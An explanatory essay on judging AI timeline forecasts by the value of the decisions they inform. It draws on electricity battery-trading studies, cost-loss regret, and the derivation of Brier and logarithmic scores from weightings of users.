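# Scoring AI timeline forecasts by the decisions they inform

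## What does it mean to score a forecast by the decisions it informs?

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, which can be any capability or event whose arrival someone can date, such as a system passing a named test or taking over a whole line of work. A full forecast is a probability distribution over dates, with a probability that the milestone arrives by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on, and often some probability that it never arrives. Most readers see a shorter form, usually a median year, by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived.

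Scoring a forecast by the decisions it informs means working out how much better or worse off someone became by acting on it. Energy traders do this when they run a price forecast through a battery's trading plan and add up the money made or lost. The usual method measures only how far the forecast fell from what happened. AI timeline forecasts inform decisions by companies that order computing hardware long before they will use it, funders who choose between research that will produce results soon and research that will produce them late, and legislators who decide when a rule should take effect.

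### Two forecasts from November 2026

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, released on 27 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together two researchers who read the same evidence differently. They were Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development. They disagreed most about the chance of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029, in which better AIs make AI research more efficient, which produces still better AIs, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months and the resulting systems outdo every human expert. Patel gives Erdil's probability as around 20% and Kokotajlo's as above 50%. Erdil himself said 10–20% over the next three years. His median year for full automation is 2040.

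Two weeks earlier, on 13 November, Patel (2026) had announced in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that his timelines had shortened. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thought AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of years away, possibly a couple of months, and he expected AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

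Erdil's 2040 and Patel's "couple of years" are forecasts of different events, so the gap of more than a decade between them doesn't measure how much they disagree. AI could match the best AI researchers in 2028, as Patel expects, and full automation might still not arrive until 2040, as in Erdil's median case. They disagree about what happens in between. Patel thinks that automating AI research will compress a great deal of progress into a single year, while Erdil thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is too thin to give it high odds.

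People often mean different things by "timelines", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz devotes a section of *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) to distinguishing them. The word may refer to the time until a system with particular capabilities exists, until it has some effect on the physical world, until humans drop out of AI research, until human decisions stop mattering, until AIs are visibly in charge, or until everyone is dead. If a user plans around one of these dates but receives a forecast of another, no scoring method will fix the mismatch.

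Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define their milestones more precisely in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives at roughly the point when a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human team without AIs. They all think this will probably happen in 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown in development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This second forecast has an event, a deadline and a probability range, which is about the minimum needed to score it.

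### Scoring by closeness

The simplest score for a forecast of a single year is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the forecast year and the actual year. Lower scores are better. If full automation arrives in 2035, a forecast of 2040 scores (2040 − 2035)² = 25. The same forecast would also score 25 if automation arrived in 2045, because the score doesn't depend on whether the forecast was too early or too late. It would score 100 if automation arrived in 2030, because squaring makes a ten-year miss count four times as much as a five-year miss.

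Squared error is also a poor fit for the median years that AI forecasters often publish, because a forecaster minimises expected squared error by stating the mean. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to 2030 and a 40% chance to 2050. Their median is 2030, which has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 20² = 160. Their mean, 2038, has a lower expected squared error of 96, even though they are sure the event won't happen that year.

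The standard measure for a yes-or-no question with a deadline is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Erdil's 20% for an explosion before 2029 will score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the explosion happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it doesn't. A forecast of exactly 50%, the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, will score 0.25 either way. The looseness in Erdil's figure also affects the score, since 10% would score 0.81 or 0.01.

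A Brier score covers one deadline at a time. To score a whole distribution over dates, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible deadline. The result is in years. If a forecast names one year with complete certainty, its CRPS is the number of years it was off by.

The Brier score is popular largely because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they truly believe. It is strictly proper because every other forecast has a worse expected score. Someone who believes the chance is 20% and says so expects a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Saying 10% instead worsens the expected score to 0.17, and saying 50% worsens it to 0.25. Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the score were the absolute difference rather than the squared difference, the same person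 would expect 0.32 for saying 20% and 0.20 for saying 0%, and so would have a reason to declare the event impossible.

A low Brier score alone is weak evidence of skill. *Forecast verification*, an online handbook from the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, points out that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to score well without knowing anything. For example, anyone can score well by forecasting a 1% chance of snow every day in a warm city. Meteorologists therefore compare the score with that of a reference forecast, the simple forecast a user would otherwise have relied on. This is usually the long-run average for the place and season, or persistence, the assumption that conditions will stay as they were at the last observation.

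### Consistency, quality and value

All of these scores measure one kind of merit. The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three. Consistency is the match between what forecasters say and what they judge likely. Quality is the match between the forecasts and what happens. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision-makers gain from using the forecasts.

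Consistency is hard to check because outsiders can't see the forecaster's private judgement. Proper scoring rules help by removing the reward for misreporting it. A forecaster can also be inconsistent without meaning to mislead, by leaving out the uncertainty. Barbara Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy calling this "an extreme form of inconsistency", and generally the one that most damages quality and value. A median year given alone is an example. A reader who heard only "2040" from Erdil would hardly guess that he also sees something like a one-in-five chance of AIs better than any human expert before 2029, and for many plans that chance matters more than the median.

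Higher-quality forecasts are often more valuable, but a forecast can also have high quality and little value, or the reverse. *Forecast verification* gives a weather example of each. In the first, a model predicts isolated thunderstorms over a region, and storms do occur there, but not at the predicted locations. The forecast scores poorly on most standard measures, yet it may be very useful to the person deciding whether to issue a public warning. In the second, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is almost always right but helps almost nobody. *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets* (Lipiecki, Maciejowska and Uniejewski, 2025) compares two electricity price forecasts with identical average errors, one of which earned a battery €24.68 and the other €0.16.

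Value can also conflict with consistency. Fog at an airport is rare and a missed warning is expensive, so the handbook's meteorologists allow that deliberately forecasting fog too often may be justified, even though squared-error scores penalize the false alarms heavily. That advice makes most sense when the forecaster can only say "fog" or "no fog". If the airport receives honest probabilities, its managers can get the same protection by acting even when the probability of fog is low, so the forecaster doesn't need to exaggerate.

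### Putting a number on value

To measure value, a scorer needs more than the forecast and the outcome. Somebody must have a choice to make, the scorer must know what each option would pay under each outcome, and there must be some rule that turns a forecast into a choice. With those in place, the definition is a subtraction:

Forecast value = payoff from acting on the forecast − payoff from acting on the reference forecast

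Payoffs can be in money or in anything else the user cares about and can measure, and losses count as negative payoffs. A forecast that doesn't change the user's choice therefore has zero value, however accurate it is.

The answer depends heavily on which reference the forecast is compared with. AI milestones have no long-run average like the one for July rainfall, so the natural candidates are a trend line or the last forecast that the user trusted. For the November update by Lifland and colleagues, one obvious reference is the team's previous round, less than three months older, in which Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. A laboratory gained nothing from the update if it would have made the same plans under either version, but it may have gained or lost a great deal if the update led it to scrap its 2027 budget.

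A raw sum is hard to compare across users, since a large company will gain more than a small one from the same good advice. The remedy is to divide by the most that any forecast could have added. That maximum comes from perfect foresight, the payoff of deciding with the outcome already known:

Share of the possible gain = forecast value ÷ (payoff with perfect foresight − payoff from acting on the reference forecast)

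A share of 1 means the user did as well as a clairvoyant, 0 means the forecast added nothing to the reference, and a negative share means the user would have done better to ignore the forecast. Meteorologists use the same fraction for their skill scores, with accuracy in place of payoff, and when they apply it to users' expenses they call the result relative value. The fraction is undefined when the reference already leads to the best possible choice, because the denominator is then zero. In the Sahara, for example, someone who assumes clear skies will nearly always make the right choice, so a forecast can add very little.

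### Two misses of three years

A timeline forecast can hurt its users by being too early or too late, and the two errors seldom do equal harm. Mowshowitz warns against plans that assume more time than AI may leave, and equally against plans that assume the crucial events will happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't.

An invented company runs a call centre and expects to need its building until an AI system can handle all of its calls. At the start of 2027 it signs a lease at $2 million a year, which runs until the year a forecast gives for that system's arrival. If the AI arrives before the lease ends, the company keeps paying for an empty building. If the lease ends first, the company rents short-term space at $2.5 million a year until the AI arrives. One forecaster says 2029 and another says 2035. The reference forecast, last year's industry consensus, is 2034. The AI arrives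 at the start of 2032.

| Lease runs until | Squared error | Total rent | Forecast value | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 (early forecast) | 9 | $11.5 million | +$2.5 million | 62.5% |
| 2035 (late forecast) | 9 | $16 million | −$2 million | −50% |
| 2034 (reference forecast) | 4 | $14 million | 0 | 0% |
| 2032 (perfect foresight) | 0 | $10 million | +$4 million | 100% |

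Both forecasters missed by three years, so their squared errors are equal. The early forecast saved the company $2.5 million compared with the consensus, even though the consensus was closer to the truth. The late forecast lost the company $2 million.

The company could have done even better by asking for a whole distribution instead of a single year. Each extra year on the lease saves $0.5 million if the AI has not yet arrived and wastes $2 million if it has, so an extra year is worth signing for only while the chance of arrival is below 20%. The company therefore needs to know when the forecaster's probability of arrival reaches 20%, which a median does not show.

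Early forecasts aren't better in general. Suppose a second company, in a city where short-term space costs $4 million a year, can recover three-quarters of the rent on an empty building by subletting it. If it signs the same leases based on the same forecasts, its bill is $16 million with the early forecast, $11.5 million with the late one, and $11 million with the old consensus.

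## How do energy traders measure what a price forecast is worth?

European power companies sell much of their electricity in the day-ahead market, an auction held the day before the electricity is used. Finland traded about 101 terawatt-hours this way in 2025, compared with less than 6 in the continuous trading that follows the auction, according to *Evaluation of Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasts for Multi-Market Optimization* (Heikkilä, 2026). For each period of the next day, producers state how much they will supply and at what price, and buyers state how much they want and what they will pay. The exchange ranks the supply offers from cheapest to most expensive, usually with wind and solar at the cheap end and fossil-fuel plants at the other. The price for the period is the one at which supply meets demand.

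A battery can profit from price swings within a day by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. Its owner needs a forecast because they have to commit before the prices come out. On the EPEX SPOT exchange, the auction is blind and the order book closes at noon on the day before delivery (EPEX SPOT, 2024). Forecasts used to cover 24 hourly prices, but since 1 October 2025 the European market has set a price for every quarter of an hour, or 96 prices a day (EPEX SPOT, *Successful Implementation of 15-Minute Market Time Unit (MTU) in SDAC*, 2025). The main studies of day-ahead trading still use hourly data, but the method works the same way with either.

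### From a forecast to a profit

1. Before noon, the forecaster predicts all 24 prices for the next day.
2. The owner books the battery to charge in the block of hours with the lowest predicted prices and to discharge in the block with the highest.
3. The auction sets the actual prices, and the owner pays and receives those, whatever the forecast said.
4. The scorer subtracts the energy lost in charging and discharging, and the cost of running the battery.
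5. The scorer compares the result with what the same battery would have earned if its owner had known all 24 prices in advance.

Lipiecki and colleagues use a battery that loses 2% of the energy on the way in and 3% on the way out. It costs €11.63 to run for each megawatt-hour (MWh) it charges, and the same again for each it discharges. If it can fill or empty itself in one hour, the profit on each MWh is:

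Profit = 0.97 × selling price − buying price ÷ 0.98 − €23.26

Suppose a forecast picks 3 a.m. as the cheapest hour and 7 p.m. as the most expensive, and the actual prices at those hours are €50 and €130. The profit is €126.10 − €51.02 − €23.26 = €51.82. If the cheapest hour was really 2 p.m., at €40, an owner with perfect foresight would have made €62.02. The regret, meaning the profit lost compared with perfect foresight, is €10.20. The predicted prices affect the profit only through the choice of hours.

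No real forecaster could avoid all of that regret. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (Mukherjee and Panda, 2026) splits the average regret into two parts. One part comes from events that nobody knows about when the bids go in, such as a power station failing overnight, so even the best possible forecast would not remove it. The other part depends on the forecasting method.

In the example, the profit is 84% of the perfect-foresight profit. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (Falezza, 2026) calls this fraction the value capture ratio. It equals the share of the possible gain when the reference is an idle battery, which earns nothing.

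The same forecast can score much lower when it is compared with a better reference forecast. In *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, Serafin and Nitka (2025) used seven forecasting methods to plan a battery's trades. On German prices for 2024, the most profitable method earned €20,624 and perfect foresight would have earned €25,659, so the value capture ratio was 80%. The simplest method, a regression fitted to the previous two years, earned €19,613. With that as the reference forecast, the most profitable method delivered only 17% of the gain possible with perfect foresight.

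Serafin and Weron (2024), in *Loss functions in regression models*, use two references that need no forecasting model. One assumes that yesterday's price differences will repeat. The other always trades in the hours that were cheapest and most expensive on average over roughly the past three years. Serafin and Weron also leave the battery idle unless the predicted gain exceeds a threshold, and they vary the cost of running it. When running the battery was free, the models that led to the most trades were the most profitable. At €100 per charge-discharge cycle, the most profitable models in 2023 and 2024 were among those that led to the fewest trades. Which forecast is worth more depends on the user's costs, as with the two companies' leases.

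### 192 forecasts of German prices

Lipiecki and colleagues studied which measures of forecast quality correlate with profit. They built 192 forecasts of German day-ahead prices from three types of model. The first was a linear regression on past prices, expected demand, expected wind and solar output, and fuel prices. The second was a small neural network with similar inputs, and the third was a regression that automatically selects predictors from a much longer list. Each type had eight versions. For each version, the researchers made seven forecasts by fitting the model to different lengths of past data, from 56 days to four years, and an eighth by averaging those seven, for a total of 64 forecasts per type.

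Lipiecki and colleagues then ran every forecast through two imaginary batteries for the five years from 2020 to 2024. Both stored 3 MWh. One could charge fully in an hour, while the other needed three hours and so had to trade in blocks of three. Each completed one cycle a day. The one-hour battery's average daily profits, per MWh, were:

| Year | Perfect foresight | Best forecast | Average forecast | Worst forecast | Average as share of perfect foresight |
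|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €6.23 | €4.32 | €3.38 | €0.45 | 54% |
| 2021 | €47.43 | €43.57 | €40.62 | €33.63 | 86% |
| 2022 | €143.18 | €134.05 | €129.45 | €115.52 | 90% |
| 2023 | €65.44 | €60.22 | €58.31 | €52.32 | 89% |
| 2024 | €109.05 | €102.57 | €94.37 | €83.38 | 87% |

The market affected earnings far more than the forecast did. In 2022, when electricity prices peaked, trading on the worst forecast earned more than trading with perfect foresight did in any other year. Still, using the best forecast instead of the worst was worth about €21,000 over 2024 to the owner of a 3 MWh battery.

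Two standard error measures for price forecasts are the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the miss, and the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss. The forecasts that earned €24.68 and €0.16 both had an MAE of 9 and an RMSE of 10. The first forecast's errors all had the same sign, so its price curve was roughly the true curve moved up or down. The second forecast's errors varied much more over the day and distorted the curve's shape.

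Adding €10 to every hour of a price forecast doesn't change which hour is cheapest or which is most expensive. Mukherjee and Panda prove more generally that an error in the overall price level costs money only through the energy the battery loses, while an error in the shape of the day costs money directly. For the German battery, a forecast that is €10 too high in every hour misstates the profit on a trade by only about 50 cents per MWh.

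To compare the measures, Lipiecki and colleagues ranked all 192 forecasts by profit and by each measure, then calculated the rank correlation between each measure's ranking and the profit ranking. They did this for every 365-day window in the test period and averaged the results. A correlation of 1 means the measure orders the forecasts exactly as profit does, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and -1 means one order is the exact reverse of the other, which is the best possible result for a measure where lower is better.

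| Measure | Correlation with profit, one-hour battery | Correlation with profit, three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| MAE | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| How much the errors vary within a day | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Match with the shape of the day | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Distance on the clock from the best hours | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Price gap at the chosen hours | 0.96 | 0.90 |

*Size of the rank correlation, ignoring its sign.*

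The 0.96 is less of a discovery than it looks. The price-gap measure takes the hours that the forecast marked as cheapest and most expensive, and adds up how far the actual prices in those hours were from the day's true minimum and maximum. Call the actual prices at the chosen hours *B* for buying and *S* for selling, and the best available prices *B\** and *S\**. Then, for a one-hour battery:

Price gap = (*S\** − *S*) + (*B* − *B\**)

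Regret = 0.97 × (*S\** − *S*) + (*B* − *B\**) ÷ 0.98

The operating cost is the same in both cases, so it cancels. Apart from the small allowances for lost energy, the two formulas are identical, so the measure was almost bound to track profit. Lipiecki and colleagues acknowledge that it is closely related to lost profit but not identical to it. The correlation is lower for the three-hour battery because its profit depends on six hours and the measure uses only two.

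The 0.80 for matching the shape of the day is more informative. That measure compares the order of all 24 forecast prices with the order of the actual ones and uses no information about the battery. But it became less dependable, and by the end of 2024 its correlation with profit for the one-hour battery had fallen to 0.26. The clock measure also fell, from 0.75 to 0.1 within a year. The researchers attribute this to solar power, which has created a second cheap period around midday, so a forecast can pick the wrong one and be off by many hours with almost no loss of profit.

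### How misleading is average error?

The low correlations for RMSE and MAE come from a group of forecasts that were all fairly good. In 2022, even the worst of the 192 captured 81% of the perfect-foresight profit. Average error may not sort such a group well but may still identify a bad forecast.

Several other results fit that reading. Heikkilä compared commercial forecasts of Finnish prices from five providers. Both before and after the switch to 15-minute prices, the provider with the lowest MAE also matched the shape of the day best and had the smallest price gap, while the provider with the highest MAE came last on both of those measures. Heikkilä did not simulate trading, but *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026) did, and found that higher forecast errors went with lower profits.

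Serafin and Nitka's results suggest the opposite. They tested their seven methods on four years of prices from Germany, Spain and New England, which gives 12 combinations of market and year. One method had the lowest RMSE in 11 of the 12 but the highest total profit in none. It often came close, though. In Germany in 2024, for example, it earned €20,553, €71 less than the most profitable method.

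Falezza argues that a forecast used to run a battery needs to put prices in the right order. The study simulates a 10 MWh battery in the German intraday market, where trading continues until 30 minutes before delivery and the battery's plan can be revised every 15 minutes. To measure order, Falezza takes every pair of time slots and checks whether the forecast ranks the more expensive one higher. The score, Kendall's rank correlation, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one.

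Falezza then made artificial forecasts by mixing the actual prices with random noise, adding more noise to make the ordering worse, and ran 24,000 simulations. The value capture ratio climbed steeply until the rank correlation reached about 0.70 and flattened from about 0.85. Forecasts with a rank correlation above a threshold somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95 captured at least 97% of the perfect-foresight revenue. The threshold depends on how the artificial forecasts are made, and it was 0.95 to 0.99 for two other ways of scrambling the prices that kept their full range.

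Falezza's results for non-artificial forecasts are a weaker case against mean absolute error (MAE) than the study's title suggests. Copying yesterday's prices gave an MAE of €30.10 per MWh, a rank correlation of zero and a value capture ratio of 32.8%. Three better forecasts had MAEs between €1.30 and €2.75 and captured more than 99%. MAE ranked all of them in the same order as the value capture ratio, but the differences in MAE were a poor guide to the differences in value. Cutting the MAE from €2.75 to €1.30 raised the ratio only from 99.2% to 99.7%, a gain Falezza values at less than €9 a day for a battery that earns about €1,750 a day.

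### A smaller error and a smaller profit

Getting the order right isn't always enough, because the owner also has to judge whether a trade will cover its costs. Mukherjee and Panda show how this can go wrong with a two-period example. A battery that loses no energy can buy 1 MWh in period 1 and sell it in period 2, at a total trading cost of 4. The actual prices will be 5 and 10, but the forecast prices are 7 and 14.

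Suppose a regulator has capped prices at 10, much as India's regulator caps prices on the Indian Energy Exchange. The owner knows that a price of 14 can't happen and cuts the forecast to 10 before using it. This can only bring the forecast closer to the actual price.

| | Forecast prices | Mean squared error | Predicted price difference | Decision | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 7 and 14 | 10 | 7 | Trade | 1 |
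| Forecast cut to the cap | 7 and 10 | 2 | 3 | Stay idle | 0 |

The mean squared error falls from (2² + 4²) ÷ 2 = 10 to (2² + 0²) ÷ 2 = 2. But the predicted price difference falls from 7 to 3, which is less than the trading cost of 4, so the battery stays idle and misses a profit of 10 − 5 − 4 = 1. Both forecasts put the two periods in the right order, so both have a perfect rank correlation. The original forecast was too high in both periods and overstated the difference between them, but it correctly put that difference above the trading cost.

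Training forecasting models on profit instead of accuracy, an approach called decision-focused learning, did not help in Mukherjee and Panda's main test, which covered 1,158 days of Indian prices. A plain average of three ordinary statistical forecasts had lower regret than any of the five decision-focused versions they tried, though it beat the best of them by only about 0.7% of the perfect-foresight profit.

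### Why the method works for batteries

Each of these studies applies a fixed decision rule to its forecasts, so the same forecast always leads to the same trades and differences in profit can't come from the traders' skill. Perfect foresight sets an upper limit on profit only if the rule makes good use of it. In one of Serafin and Weron's tests for 2021, several forecasts earned more per trade than perfect foresight did, because the rule allowed trades that lost money. The battery cost €100 a cycle to run, but the rule was to trade whenever the predicted gain before that cost was above a lower threshold, such as €50. On a day with a true gain of €55, an owner with perfect foresight would trade and lose €45, while an owner with a forecast of €49 would stay idle and lose nothing.

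The payoff is in money, and it can be calculated even for choices that were never made, because the auction produces a price for every hour, including those when the battery did nothing. Lipiecki and colleagues therefore didn't need to own a battery to work out what each of the 192 forecasts would have earned. The same calculation would be much harder for AI milestones, which have no daily market price.

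Daily auctions also provide more than 1,800 trials in five years, so a lucky guess on one day counts for little. Even a full year may not be enough to show which forecast is best. Serafin and Nitka found that a different forecast performed best in Germany in each of their four years, and *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026) examines whether trading profit can reliably distinguish better forecasts from worse ones.

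Finally, the battery has to be too small to move the price, because the scorer assumes that the published prices would have been the same without the battery's trades. That is reasonable for 3 MWh in the German market, but a very large battery would raise the price in the hour it bought and lower it in the hour it sold. In the earlier example, a battery with perfect foresight earned €62.02 per MWh by buying at €40 and selling at €130. If its own orders moved those prices to €55 and €115, it would earn only €32.17. Many small batteries acting on the same forecast would have the same effect, making the price difference smaller than the forecast predicted.

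## Is squared error itself a score of decisions?

Root mean squared error was a poor guide to battery profits in the German price study, but squared error measures the losses of another group of users exactly. Suppose a country has many small power stations, each producing 1 MWh at a fixed cost and running whenever the forecast price is above that cost. The forecast is €60 and the actual price is €50. Stations with costs below €50 are right to run, and those with costs above €60 are right to stay off. Those in between run and sell at a loss. If there is one station for every euro of cost, ten stations lose an average of €5 each, or €50 in total. That is half the squared error, which is (60 − 50)² = 100.

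Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) prove the general version in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, where an investor pays a fixed sum for an uncertain return. Squared error is always twice the total regret of such investors when their costs are spread evenly. A battery owner is not such an investor, because a forecast that is €10 too high all day hardly affects a battery, though it misleads some power stations. Choosing between squared error and profit therefore means choosing whose decisions to count, and the same is true of choosing the Brier score for AI milestones.

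### One user's regret

A hypothetical warehouse company can spend $1 million to make the building it is putting up suitable for robots that can pack any item. If it doesn't, and such robots arrive by the end of 2030, it will have to convert the building for $10 million. This is a cost–loss decision, a choice between paying a known cost for protection and risking a larger loss. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this way of counting costs to a 1922 paper by Ångström on weather warnings.

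The cost–loss ratio, *c*, is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents, so here it is 0.1. For each dollar at risk, protection costs *c*, while going unprotected costs *p* on average, where *p* is the probability of the event. The company should therefore protect itself when *p* is greater than *c*, which here means paying the $1 million if it gives the robots more than a 10% chance.

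With perfect foresight, the company would pay $1 million if the robots were coming and nothing if they weren't. Its regret, as a fraction of the $10 million loss, is:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | 0 | *c* |
| Unprotected | 1 − *c* | 0 |

If the robots arrive and the building isn't ready, the company pays $10 million instead of $1 million, a regret of 0.9. If it prepares for robots that don't come, it wastes $1 million, a regret of 0.1.

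### From regret to the Brier score

Suppose many users act on the same forecast. Each has the same amount to lose, but their cost–loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only users with a ratio below *p* protect themselves.

If the event happens, the users with ratios above *p* have no protection. Their regrets fall in a straight line from 1 − *p*, for a user at the threshold, to 0, for a user whose protection costs as much as the loss. On a graph, these regrets form a right triangle with two short sides of length 1 − *p*, so they add up to (1 − *p*)² ÷ 2.

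If the event doesn't happen, the users with ratios below *p* have paid unnecessarily. Their regrets rise from 0 to *p*, forming a triangle with an area of *p*² ÷ 2.

Doubling the two areas gives (1 − *p*)² and *p*², which is the Brier score. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) has the same factor of two. Flores and colleagues omit the factor when they state the result, but a constant factor doesn't change which forecaster scores best.

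Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. If it happens, users with ratios above 0.2 will have gone unprotected, and their total regret will be 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32. Doubling that gives 0.64, the Brier score calculated earlier.

The derivation also shows which users account for the gap between two forecasters' scores. If Kokotajlo's forecast is taken as exactly 50%, someone with a ratio of 0.05 would protect on either forecast, and someone with 0.7 would protect on neither. The two forecasts lead to different choices only for users with ratios between 0.2 and 0.5. If there is no explosion, Erdil will score 0.21 better, entirely because those users would have wasted money by following Kokotajlo. If there is one, Kokotajlo will score 0.39 better because the same users would have gone unprotected by following Erdil.

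### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Lower is again better. Among forecasting sites, Metaculus uses the logarithmic score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

The logarithmic score comes from the same regrets with different weights. Instead of counting all users equally, multiply each user's regret by 1 ÷ (*c*(1 − *c*)) before adding up:

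If the event happens: ∫ from *p* to 1 of (1 − *c*) ÷ (*c*(1 − *c*)) d*c* = ∫ from *p* to 1 of 1 ÷ *c* d*c* = −ln *p*

If it does not: ∫ from 0 to *p* of *c* ÷ (*c*(1 − *c*)) d*c* = ∫ from 0 to *p* of 1 ÷ (1 − *c*) d*c* = −ln(1 − *p*)

The weight is 4 for a user with a ratio of 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 and about 101 at 0.01. It rises symmetrically as the ratio approaches 1. Users with very cheap protection therefore count for much more than in the Brier score.

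Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. Only users with ratios between 0.001 and 0.01 would have acted differently on the two forecasts, and they make up less than 1% of an evenly spread population. The logarithmic scores are further apart, at 4.6 and 6.9. The difference between 1% and 0.1% barely affects the Brier score, but it may be all that matters when deciding whether to take a cheap precaution against a disaster.

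### Every proper score is a weighting of users

Other weights produce other scores, and for yes-or-no events this method produces all the proper ones. Apart from technical conditions and constants that don't affect rankings, every proper score has the form:

Score = ∫ from 0 to 1 of *w*(*c*) × regret at *c* d*c*

The weight *w*(*c*) can't be negative. For the Brier score, it is 2 at every cost–loss ratio. If all the weight is on a single ratio, the score is the regret of a user with that ratio. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the formula to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966. Savage described proper scores in general in 1971, and Schervish recognised in 1989 that the formula adds up decisions with different cost–loss ratios. Ehm and colleagues later extended the formula to forecasts of averages and quantiles.

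Any such weighting gives a proper score. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 20%. By that belief, each user does best to protect only if their ratio is below 0.2, which is what they will do if the forecaster says 20%. Saying 30% would mislead the users with ratios between 0.2 and 0.3 and help nobody. The forecaster therefore expects a worse score for saying 30% if those users have any weight, and the same score if they have none. In the second case, the score is proper but not strictly proper. It is harder to prove that every proper score comes from such a weighting.

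Much the same argument applies to decisions with more than two options. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) describes a general method that scores a forecast by the loss from the action that would be best if the forecast were correct. The score is always proper, because an honest forecast leads to the action the forecaster believes is best, and a false one can't improve on that. This holds for a battery owner who makes the best possible use of a price forecast, but it may not hold for one who follows a cruder trading rule.

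Brehmer and Gneiting use the same method to repair improper scores. When the score is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believes 20% does best by saying 0%. The repair lets people say 20% but scores them as if they had said 0%. The repaired score treats any forecast below 50% as a "no" and any forecast above 50% as a "yes", so it counts wrong calls. This score is twice the regret of a user with a ratio of 0.5, for whom a missed event and a false alarm are equally bad.

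Counting right and wrong calls is very common in machine learning. Flores and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no predictions at two of them. But as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, a score based on one user can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of that user's threshold. The warehouse company would make the same choice at 11% as at 95%, so its regret doesn't show which forecast was better.

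### Four milestones and two forecasters

Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose they forecast whether four AI milestones will arrive by a deadline, and the first two do.

| Milestone | Arrived? | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 3 | No | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 4 | No | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Average Brier score | | 0.213 | 0.25 |

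A has the better Brier score, having made three excellent forecasts and one bad one. B might as well have tossed a coin.

The warehouse company, with its ratio of 0.1, would still have done better with B. Following A, it would have protected only against milestone 1 and been unprotected when milestone 2 arrived, for a regret of 0.9. Following B, it would have protected against all four milestones and wasted money on the last two, for a total regret of 0.2. A user with a ratio of 0.6 would have done better with A. Following A, this user would also have been unprotected when milestone 2 arrived, but for a regret of only 0.4. Following B, the user would have been unprotected for both milestones that arrived, for a total regret of 0.8.

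A Murphy diagram shows every user at once. Ehm and colleagues named it after Allan Murphy, who drew similar charts for weather forecasts in 1977. The cost–loss ratio runs along the bottom from 0 to 1, regret runs up the side, and each forecaster has a line. These are some points on the lines for A and B, using total regret over the four milestones:

| Cost–loss ratio | Regret with A | Regret with B | Better forecaster |
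|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Tie |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0.12 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | A |
| 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Tie |

A's line jumps at 0.08, where users stop protecting against milestone 2, and the lines cross at one-third. B is better only between those two points, about a quarter of the range. The area under each line is half that forecaster's total Brier score, so A, whose area is smaller, scores better overall.

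A also has the better logarithmic score, but only just, at 0.67 against 0.69. If A had said 0.07 instead of 0.08 for the second milestone, B would have won on the logarithmic score, but A would still have won comfortably on the Brier score.

When one forecaster's line is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well on every proper score, so the choice of weights hardly matters. This is guaranteed on average if both forecasters make ideal use of what they know and one knows everything the other does. Real forecasters seldom meet those conditions. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

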